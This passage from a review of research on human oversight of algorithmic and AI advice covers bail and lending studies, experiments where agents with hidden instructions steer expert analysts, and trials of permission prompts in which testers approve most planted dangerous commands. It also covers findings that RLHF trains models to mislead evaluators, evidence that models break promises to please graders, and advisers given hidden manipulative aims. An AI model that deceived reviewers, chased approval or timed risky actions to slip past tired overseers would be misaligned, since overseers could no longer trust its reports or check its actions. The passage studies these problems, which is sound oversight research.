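Both effects are also small compared with the recommended changes. The Kentucky legislature recommended lenient bail for every low- and moderate-risk defendant, and 69% of them had not been getting it. A 15-point rise closes less than a quarter of that gap. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement from about 30% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of a little under a fifth. That is close to the result from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose lay participants switched to the program's answer in 23% of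 disagreements.

Kentucky's larger average effect may have to do with the lack of competing advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges setting bail seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In Kentucky, no prosecutor reviews a case before the first bail decision, and the defendant isn't on the phone call, so the judge hears little that might outweigh the tool's advice.

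Fear of blame is the best-supported explanation for the influence that recommendations have. It explains why Kentucky judges changed their decisions when they had little new information, and why judges were more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before elections. The case against anchoring is much weaker because anchoring, unlike fear of blame, would change a judge's own estimate of the risk, and none of these studies recorded whether that estimate changed.

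If recommendations influence reviewers mainly through blame, whoever sets the cutoffs between recommendations can sway reviewers without changing the predictions. Kentucky's legislature did this openly to make bail more lenient, and an agency could do it to make decisions stricter. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its risk tool from recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may explain only part of the fall.

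## Loan decisions in field trials and experiments with bank staff

Although banks see every default on the loans they make, there is less evidence about how scores sway their staff than about how they sway judges and doctors. Two field trials randomly varied what real lenders could see or do, and one large experiment had bank staff choose between borrowers in a game played for small sums. None of these three studies deliberately included errors in the advice.

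### From the score to the loan

A bank can compute a credit score itself or buy one from an agency such as SCHUFA in Germany. SCHUFA bases its scores on the assumption that people with similar characteristics will behave alike. Some systems also propose a decision, such as a credit limit.

Lenders differ in what they let the officer change. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, lends to very small businesses that have no audited accounts, so its loan officers collect the figures themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then approves or rejects the application. The committee can change the size and length of the loan but not the interest rate. It can also pass a hard case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

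A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, just as a court finds out how defendants behave only if it releases them. This can make a harmful score look useful. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people and 100 default. It then adopts a score that leads officers to refuse 100 people from a similar group of 1,000. Of those refused, 15 would have defaulted and 85 would have repaid. The default rate falls from 10% to 9.4%. But if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower, the bank loses money overall, because avoiding 15 defaults makes up for turning away only 60 good borrowers. The bank sees the lower default rate but can't tell that 85 of the people it refused would have repaid.

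### Showing the score before or after a decision

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a four-month trial in eight BancaMia branches. A computer randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. In the first group, the committee never saw a score. In the second, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could revise. The second and third groups correspond to AI-first and AI-second review, although the score came from a simple statistical model and came without a recommendation.

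| | No score | Score first | Score second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time per application (minutes) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Amount approved, as a share of the amount requested | 97.9% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

The scores mainly made committees more willing to decide. After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the scores cut the share of undecided cases by 4.6 percentage points, from 11%.

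The scores contained little new information, because the bank computed them from the same file the committee was reading. In the third group, about three quarters of the increase in decisions came before the committee had seen the score. Seeing the score then changed only 8 of 523 provisional decisions. In seven of these, the committee had planned to refer the case to a manager and approved the loan instead. In the eighth, it had planned to approve the loan and referred the case instead.

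Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores worked mostly by changing incentives. Committee members knew that their colleagues would soon have a number to compare with their judgment, which may have made them use the file more carefully. But a committee can also use a score to deflect blame if the loan goes bad, and the researchers could not determine which explanation was right. Committees spent about 16% longer on each application when a score was available, and the extra time went mainly to large, difficult loans. This fits the idea that they worked harder, because people who only wanted protection from blame would have little reason to take longer. Being asked for a provisional decision may also have encouraged some committees to commit themselves, since they were free to change their minds.

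The trial also tests anchoring, because the second and third groups differed only in when they saw the score. The differences in their rejection rates, loan sizes and default rates were small enough to be due to chance. But the trial could easily have missed an effect. Loan officers had already screened out weak applicants, so without a score, committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. By the third month, committees were also deciding as many cases without a score as with one, which suggests that they had learned to guess the score.

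A comparison with eight similar branches outside the trial suggests that lending did not get worse, which it should have done if committees had begun to follow the score and ignore what the loan officer knew. Default rates fell by 1.2 percentage points in the trial branches, although the estimate is only weakly significant. These branches made about as many loans as before, so the fall probably did not come from turning more people away.

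### Letting lenders adjust the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) covers 428 suppliers that lent to business customers by letting them pay later. Unlike BancaMia, where the score was new, these suppliers already relied on a model. A company called Credit2B gave them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer, both based on a neural network's predictions of late payment. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many for its staff to study closely.

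Many suppliers restricted how far staff could depart from the recommendation, and most used Credit2B's report as paperwork for approving credit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so staff could depart from the recommendation and still have the paperwork they needed. Staff were told to use it to add their "expertise and private information".

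The suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. Both groups saw the same recommendations, so at least some of the earlier compliance must have come from company rules or the effort of departing from the model. The trial can't show how much the recommendation influenced what staff believed, because no group worked without it. The slider also started at the model's figure, which may have anchored those who used it.

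Total lending didn't change, but suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among their customers than among the other suppliers' customers. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

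Discretion worsened repayment among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Staff may have accepted this risk to win business, since orders rose much more at the suppliers with the slider. An override that looks like a mistake in the repayment records could therefore have been profitable. The trial was short, the researchers did not preregister their subgroup comparisons, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

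*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers at an online small-business lender who decide on an AI's recommendations. The officers added more profit when they had more information that was hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. In a randomized experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that automated decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and had 6.8% lower default rates. The human decisions did worse mainly on riskier and more complex loans. That experiment compared people with a machine, so it does not show what happens when people review the machine's proposals.

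A third study, *The Power of Disagreement*, found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### Overseers of fair and discriminatory advice

European lawmakers often rely on human oversight to stop AI systems from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this approach with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

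The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The applicants also did sums for five minutes as a measure of job performance. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model on the results. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" model excluded gender and nationality.

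Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account. Bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid, so they had a reason to choose well. These are the average repayments on loans of 100 points:

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
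|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The bankers did about as well as chance, and the AI did not help them. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. If the advice caused all of that difference, the flip rate was about 10 percentage points, compared with 72 in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

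Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They calculate that bankers with the generic AI gave up 10 points per loan by choosing for themselves. The true loss may be smaller, because the researchers trained the models on these same applicants and had no separate group to test them on. But the bankers' own choices were no better than chance, so even a much weaker model could have helped.

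Overseers did not correct the biased advice. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated it equally fair. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no clear preference for either. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but not German participants' bias against Italians. With the generic AI, participants chose fewer Italians. The researchers' accounts of its effect on gender bias differ. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, finds that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them, while part of the full report describes only a weaker preference for women.

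When participants overrode the AI, their own preferences helped determine whom they chose instead. People who had said beforehand that they preferred Italians or Germans were more likely to choose people of that nationality. These preferences mattered about as much with either AI as without one. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a biased system's advice without making the outcome fairer.

Even if an AI changes only one loan decision in ten, it will clearly bias who gets loans over thousands of decisions if those changes always favour the same nationality. Participants seemed to have little insight into their own behaviour, since those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. The 13 who were interviewed generally put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

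Unlike loan officers, participants in the experiment could not refuse both applicants, ask for documents or get into trouble over a default. With no trouble to fear, they had little reason to follow the AI to avoid blame, so bank employees might follow it more often at work. Because participants had to choose one of two borrowers, the experiment also could not show whether the AI made them more reluctant to lend, as an algorithm did in Green and Chen's mock loan task.

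### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Having an employee sign each loan refusal may not be enough for a bank to satisfy this rule. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice considered more than whether a person had formally approved the decision.

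A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court hearing her case objected that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had computed it.

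The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's account of lending practice, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The ruling does not ban scoring. The regulation still allows automated decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

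The legal question is now how much the score influences the decision, which is harder to establish than who signed it. As in Dane County, a high rate of agreement does not settle this, because a bank that can see the same missed payments might refuse most low-scoring applicants even without the score.

A bank could measure a score's influence by hiding the score in a random set of files, as the Dane County trial did. By that standard, BancaMia's committees probably did not rely heavily on the score, since seeing it changed so few of their provisional decisions. Suppliers whose rules bound them to Credit2B's recommended limit almost certainly relied heavily on it, even if an employee approved every account.

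### What a trial with planted errors would add

Unlike the clinical trials, these lending studies did not plant wrong advice in a real queue of applications, so they don't show how often loan officers catch it. The Joint Research Centre's generic AI gave biased advice, but the borrowers it recommended still repaid more than the ones the bankers chose. BancaMia's scores and Credit2B's recommendations were also mostly useful, and people who rely little on good advice may still miss bad advice.

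A bank could run such a trial without refusing anyone unfairly by mixing old applications into the daily queue. It could attach wrong scores to some of them and hide the scores from a random half of the officers. Comparing the two halves would show how often officers catch a wrong score and how often they would have decided correctly without seeing it. The bank would also need to include some correct scores, to count how often officers overrule them.

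Testing officers on old loan files would miss part of what they contribute, because they can't visit a restaurant as it was three years ago. The files would also show outcomes only for applicants who got loans. To find out whether officers are right to overturn a "decline", a bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept that some will default.

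## Trials and logs of people reviewing AI agents

The judges, doctors and loan officers in earlier trials each reviewed one recommendation about one case, and could usually check it against a file that the AI had not written. Given a description of a task, an AI agent does the work itself. It plans the task, writes and runs code, and reports the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file.

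A reviewer may face dozens of small proposals in one sitting, while the agent makes some of the most important choices as it writes the code, without asking for approval. Reviewers also have far more to read than they have time for, and they learn about the work mainly from the agent's own account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. A reviewer who distrusts an agent's summary may have to redo the analysis, whereas a loan officer who distrusts a score can check the applicant's accounts.

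### A trial with randomly assigned preferences

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment changed. The German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8.

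Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service that farms could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% before it would extend the service, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the way to an estimate, each participant had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the options:

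| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant, a coin flip for every choice decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent got its instructions in a hidden prompt. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

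On the four choices, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time (50% by chance), which gives the flip rate of 72 percentage points. Those who had no view of their own lost little by following the agent, since both options were sound. But participants who had already taken a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. Anchoring on the first answer they saw is unlikely to explain these switches, because these participants already had answers of their own. The agent's arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have thought the point wasn't worth contesting.

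KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first on 77% of the decisions, and that on 39% of them participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Anchoring could have influenced participants when the agent spoke first, but the trial can't show how much, because the researchers did not vary who spoke first.

The agent made no false claims. It influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other. Its influence partly fits the definition of manipulation because it had instructions that participants couldn't see. However, the hidden aim was arbitrary, and following it did no harm. Advisers told to promote a worse option are a harder test.

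### How the four choices settled the recommendation

The agent's preference had much less effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when their agent favoured it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.069). This estimate is less precise than the others because each participant made four analytical choices but only one recommendation.

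Yet the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The four choices affected the estimate, and the recommendation depended on whether the estimate met the board's threshold. Suppose the service raises yields per hectare by 5%, but the farms that use it also spend 3% more. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2%. If the threshold is between 2% and 5%, the service will meet it only if the analyst measures yield per hectare rather than yield per unit of cost.

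By the time participants reached the recommendation, most had an estimate that favored one option, which left the agent little to influence. Some may still have gone against their own estimate to agree with the agent. The agent's preference made this 23 percentage points more common, but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.110). The 82% figure is imprecise because it comes from an exploratory analysis of about 50 recommendations. The mechanism is hard to doubt, though, because the choices feed directly into the estimate.

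A manager who approves only the final report would have little chance of noticing the agent's influence, because the code runs, the method is respectable, and the recommendation follows from the estimate. To notice it, the manager would have to know which other methods were available and what they would have shown.

### What the analysts said afterwards

When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating whose recommendation it was, 52% said it was more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been set in advance, and participants who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

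The evidence that participants didn't notice the agent's influence is weaker than it looks. People who learn a good argument from a colleague usually repeat the argument when asked for their reasons, without mentioning the colleague. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. The clearer lesson for anyone who audits such work is that a written justification can be fluent, correct and sincere even when a coin flip determined the choice.

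### How far the trial's results apply

The trial used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. Experts working in their own field would probably hold firmer views. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but with 50 participants the researchers could have detected only large differences.

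The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They could therefore have chosen an analysis that favored the early results, but that could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

The instruction to advocate matters more. An ordinary agent might present both options or ask the analyst to choose, and would then sway fewer decisions. But it would not be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Unlike coin flips, which push different analysts in different directions, a default preference pushes everyone who uses the model the same way. If twenty teams then reach the same conclusion, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

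Since none of the options was wrong, the trial doesn't show how often analysts would catch an agent's mistakes. It does suggest that working without an agent would be a poor way to avoid its influence. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An agent can help someone write correct code without recommending how to measure productivity, so these gains may not depend on such recommendations.

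### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The analysts could converse with the agent. Most approvals of an agent's work are quicker, because the reviewer sees a command and clicks yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. The company published the figure in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default for several groups of customers.

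Users can approve 97% of prompts and still be reviewing very carefully. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts should be rejected. A user who reads every prompt and rejects exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate. A user who rejects 30 at random without reading any has the same rate, but on average stops only about one of the 30 that should be rejected.

Anthropic offers two other signs of inattention. The first is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some proposals. But plans differ from single commands, most of which are routine. A plan contains many decisions to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want a small change. The second sign is that 62% of users, according to the announcement, have tried to avoid the prompts, either by turning the checks off at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed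 instructions to the computer). This shows that people find the prompts a nuisance, but it doesn't show how well they read the ones that remain.

Planting a bad proposal is a better test, and Anthropic commissioned one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%. The announcement's counts imply this breakdown:

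| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

As the right-hand column shows, human review would have added little to the automated check. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the check alone. A company that relies on a person to catch what the check misses needs to know the 5% rate, because the 13.6% average overstates how many of those commands the person would catch.

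The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but unless the vendor timed the swap at random, the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers were in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so some may have approved an alarming command because nothing there seemed worth protecting. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, so the check's 89% may partly reflect a tendency to block commands whether or not they are harmful. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Still, these problems would have to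 account for a very large difference to reverse the comparison.

Records of real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

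None of this shows that the prompts swayed anyone's judgment. A tester who clicks "yes" without reading has no opinion of the command for the prompt to influence. The low catch rate looks more like testers skipping the check than like anchoring. Hiding the agent's proposal until reviewers had recorded an opinion would make little sense, because they had no reason to expect the command. Showing fewer prompts might help more. Under the new default, Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

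### An error hidden in a finished analysis

Errors in an agent's long pieces of work are harder to find than a dangerous command, which is at least visible in the prompt. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, for which they watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, design and product management. The participants talked aloud as they spent 30 minutes using a coding agent on a task that the company had used to assess job applicants.

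The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the written instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in. In pilot runs, the agent built one from the same variables it then used to make predictions, an error data scientists call *label leakage*. For example, if every employee who worked late is labelled as having left, working late will appear to predict leaving. The agent's model appeared to be at least 90% accurate, but it gave no information about who leaves.

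Fifteen of the 20 participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of those models contained the error. None of the 11 participants with a faulty model noticed, although four were classed as experts based on their self-rated experience and skills. Only two of the 20 recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Eight of the 20 could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, despite having had the instructions in front of them.

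Participants who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. Two designers submitted complete analyses but could not answer any of the questions about how their models worked. One of them had asked the agent whether the result met all the requirements, and an engineer had used agents to criticise each other's work. The designer's and the engineer's analyses were complete, but both contained the leakage. Checking a finished product against a list of requirements does not show whether its main figure is meaningful.

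Ma and colleagues measured participants' trust in AI beforehand. Those who trusted it more were more confident in the finished work, but their work was no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved. This is a better test of self-knowledge than the justifications in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, because the researchers compared what people said with recordings of what they did. But participants had described their usual work, and some behaved differently because this task was unfamiliar.

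Ma and colleagues did not have a group do the main task without an agent, so they cannot show that the agent caused people to miss the error. A second exercise suggests that part of the difficulty has nothing to do with agents. Participants reviewed another flawed analysis without AI, and more than half of them caught most of the mistakes visible in its wording. Almost nobody caught mistakes that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were practically zero, and all 20 participants missed the mistake.

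The study can only suggest explanations, because it involved so few people, at one company, for half an hour. But it found a problem that more time with the file might not solve. One designer kept reading the agent's output while admitting to being unable to pick out any issues in it, and a reviewer in that position cannot provide a check, however attentive.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

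The participants had learned their skills beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents will erode such skills, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice the more a machine does, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

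According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse in two ways. People who no longer write code or analyse data gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work, and beginners may never acquire it. A long series of routine approvals also dulls attention, so that even skilled reviewers lose track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among users of automation, programmers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

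The argument about attention has better support than the one about loss of skill. The catch rate fell during Anthropic's experiment, as we would expect if reviewers' attention declined, although rest might restore it by the next morning. Loss of skill would take months or years, and the studies in this section last an hour or two. Ma and colleagues' participants failed to understand a model they had not built, but their general ability may have been unchanged. Essay writing is also very different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is an indirect measure of the ability to find errors.

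Some evidence from other fields goes against the argument. Judges in Virginia followed their sentencing tool less over the years. The analysts who worked with Claude Code produced far fewer serious errors than those without it, so the combined work could still be better than before despite a modest loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues would reply that such an average hides the rare failure that only a skilled person can catch.

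They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is running. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. To find out whether skills decline, researchers could assign some workers to use an agent for several months and others to do the same work unaided, then ask both groups to find planted errors.

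Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that could arise even without lasting damage to anyone's skills. Developers often judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users will then check even less. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and cite evidence for its separate parts, such as people's preference for models that agree with them. An agent trained this way could also learn which failures its users tend to overlook. If it learned to leave its riskiest commands until late in a session, reviewers like those in Anthropic's experiment would stop about one in twenty of them.

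## Experiments with persuasive advisers and advisers with hidden aims

In the clinical trials, researchers planted errors but did not try to talk anyone into accepting them. A misaligned model could argue for its proposal, answer objections and leave out inconvenient facts. The worry about such a model rests on four premises:

- Training gives the model an aim its developers do not want, such as winning approval for its own sake.
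- The model influences which cases go to a human reviewer and how the reviewer sees them described.
- Reviewers move towards what the model recommends.
- They do not notice that the model is steering them.

If all four are true, escalation sends the hardest cases to someone whose judgment the model can influence, and that person's approval offers little protection.

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are only partly true. A hidden aim can come from a vendor's instructions rather than from training, as with lending software set up to earn commission. Noticing the bias helps only if people can then correct for it. Researchers have mostly tested whether people move towards the advice, and much less often whether a model would choose which cases to give biased advice on.

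### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss some kinds of error, the training can reward answers that contain them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness.

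In the first of two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

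Approval in this table covers all answers. The catch rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Questions, model of ratings for this task | +6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 70% | 52% |

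Correctness barely changed after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. But the wrong answers now had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and the wrong programs were harder to read.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the setup may explain much of this result. The models that supplied the reward for the questions never received the passage, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training received a shortened passage, which in 86% to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general chatbot ratings with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They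 did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but the people in the experiment still accepted more of the wrong answers. The experiment shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and whoever rewards it cannot check its answers. Developers can easily stop cutting passages short, but it is harder to get reliable ratings on tasks that people struggle to judge. Human reviewers are also most likely to approve something wrong on those tasks.

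### Models that follow the grader

A model can produce answers that win approval without having any notion of approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores them in training, rewards. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour because, if the grader rewards honesty, a model that aims for a high score and a model that does what its developers intend will both be honest.

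The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish. The measure of interest is

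$$\text{gap} = P(\text{break promise} \mid \text{grader rewards finishing}) - P(\text{break promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

It matters that the documents give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences. When the researchers described only one party's preference in preliminary experiments, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time in an early version, and 87% and 9% of the time in a late version, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The balance between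 parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

This is better evidence than Wen and colleagues' that training can produce a model that pursues approval, because changing the model's belief about the grader changed what it did. But the versions had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The documents also did more than change that belief, as both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking in the early version well below its usual rate, probably by making honesty more prominent.

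The bigger gap is between an automated grader and a human reviewer. The o3 versions broke a promise to finish a task, but they did not try to persuade a person to approve anything. Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include a monitor that watches a model in use, though they tested beliefs only about graders in training. A model might also have preferences unrelated to approval. Slama, Souly and colleagues point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that worries about misalignment assume that models have consistent preferences and act on them, and that researchers have done little rigorous testing of either assumption.

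### Advisers told to promote a worse option

To study steering, researchers can write an aim into a model's instructions instead of waiting for the model to develop its own. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, with 233 people recruited through the Chinese app WeChat and the research platform Prolific. The study appeared in PNAS in September 2026.

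Each participant considered either three purchases or three emotional problems. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing platform. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each purchase or problem came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. For purchases, the worse options were a product that did not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. For emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

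Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The adviser was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. A neutral version tried to help. A second version had a hidden aim of scoring points, with 100 for moving the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the best. A third version had the same aim and a list of influence tactics from psychological research, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

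According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published paper reports that advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly 5 to 8. Odds make an effect look larger than percentages do. If 10% of people would have preferred the worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by 5 raises that to 36%, and multiplying by 8 raises it to 47%. The largest shifts in the study were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

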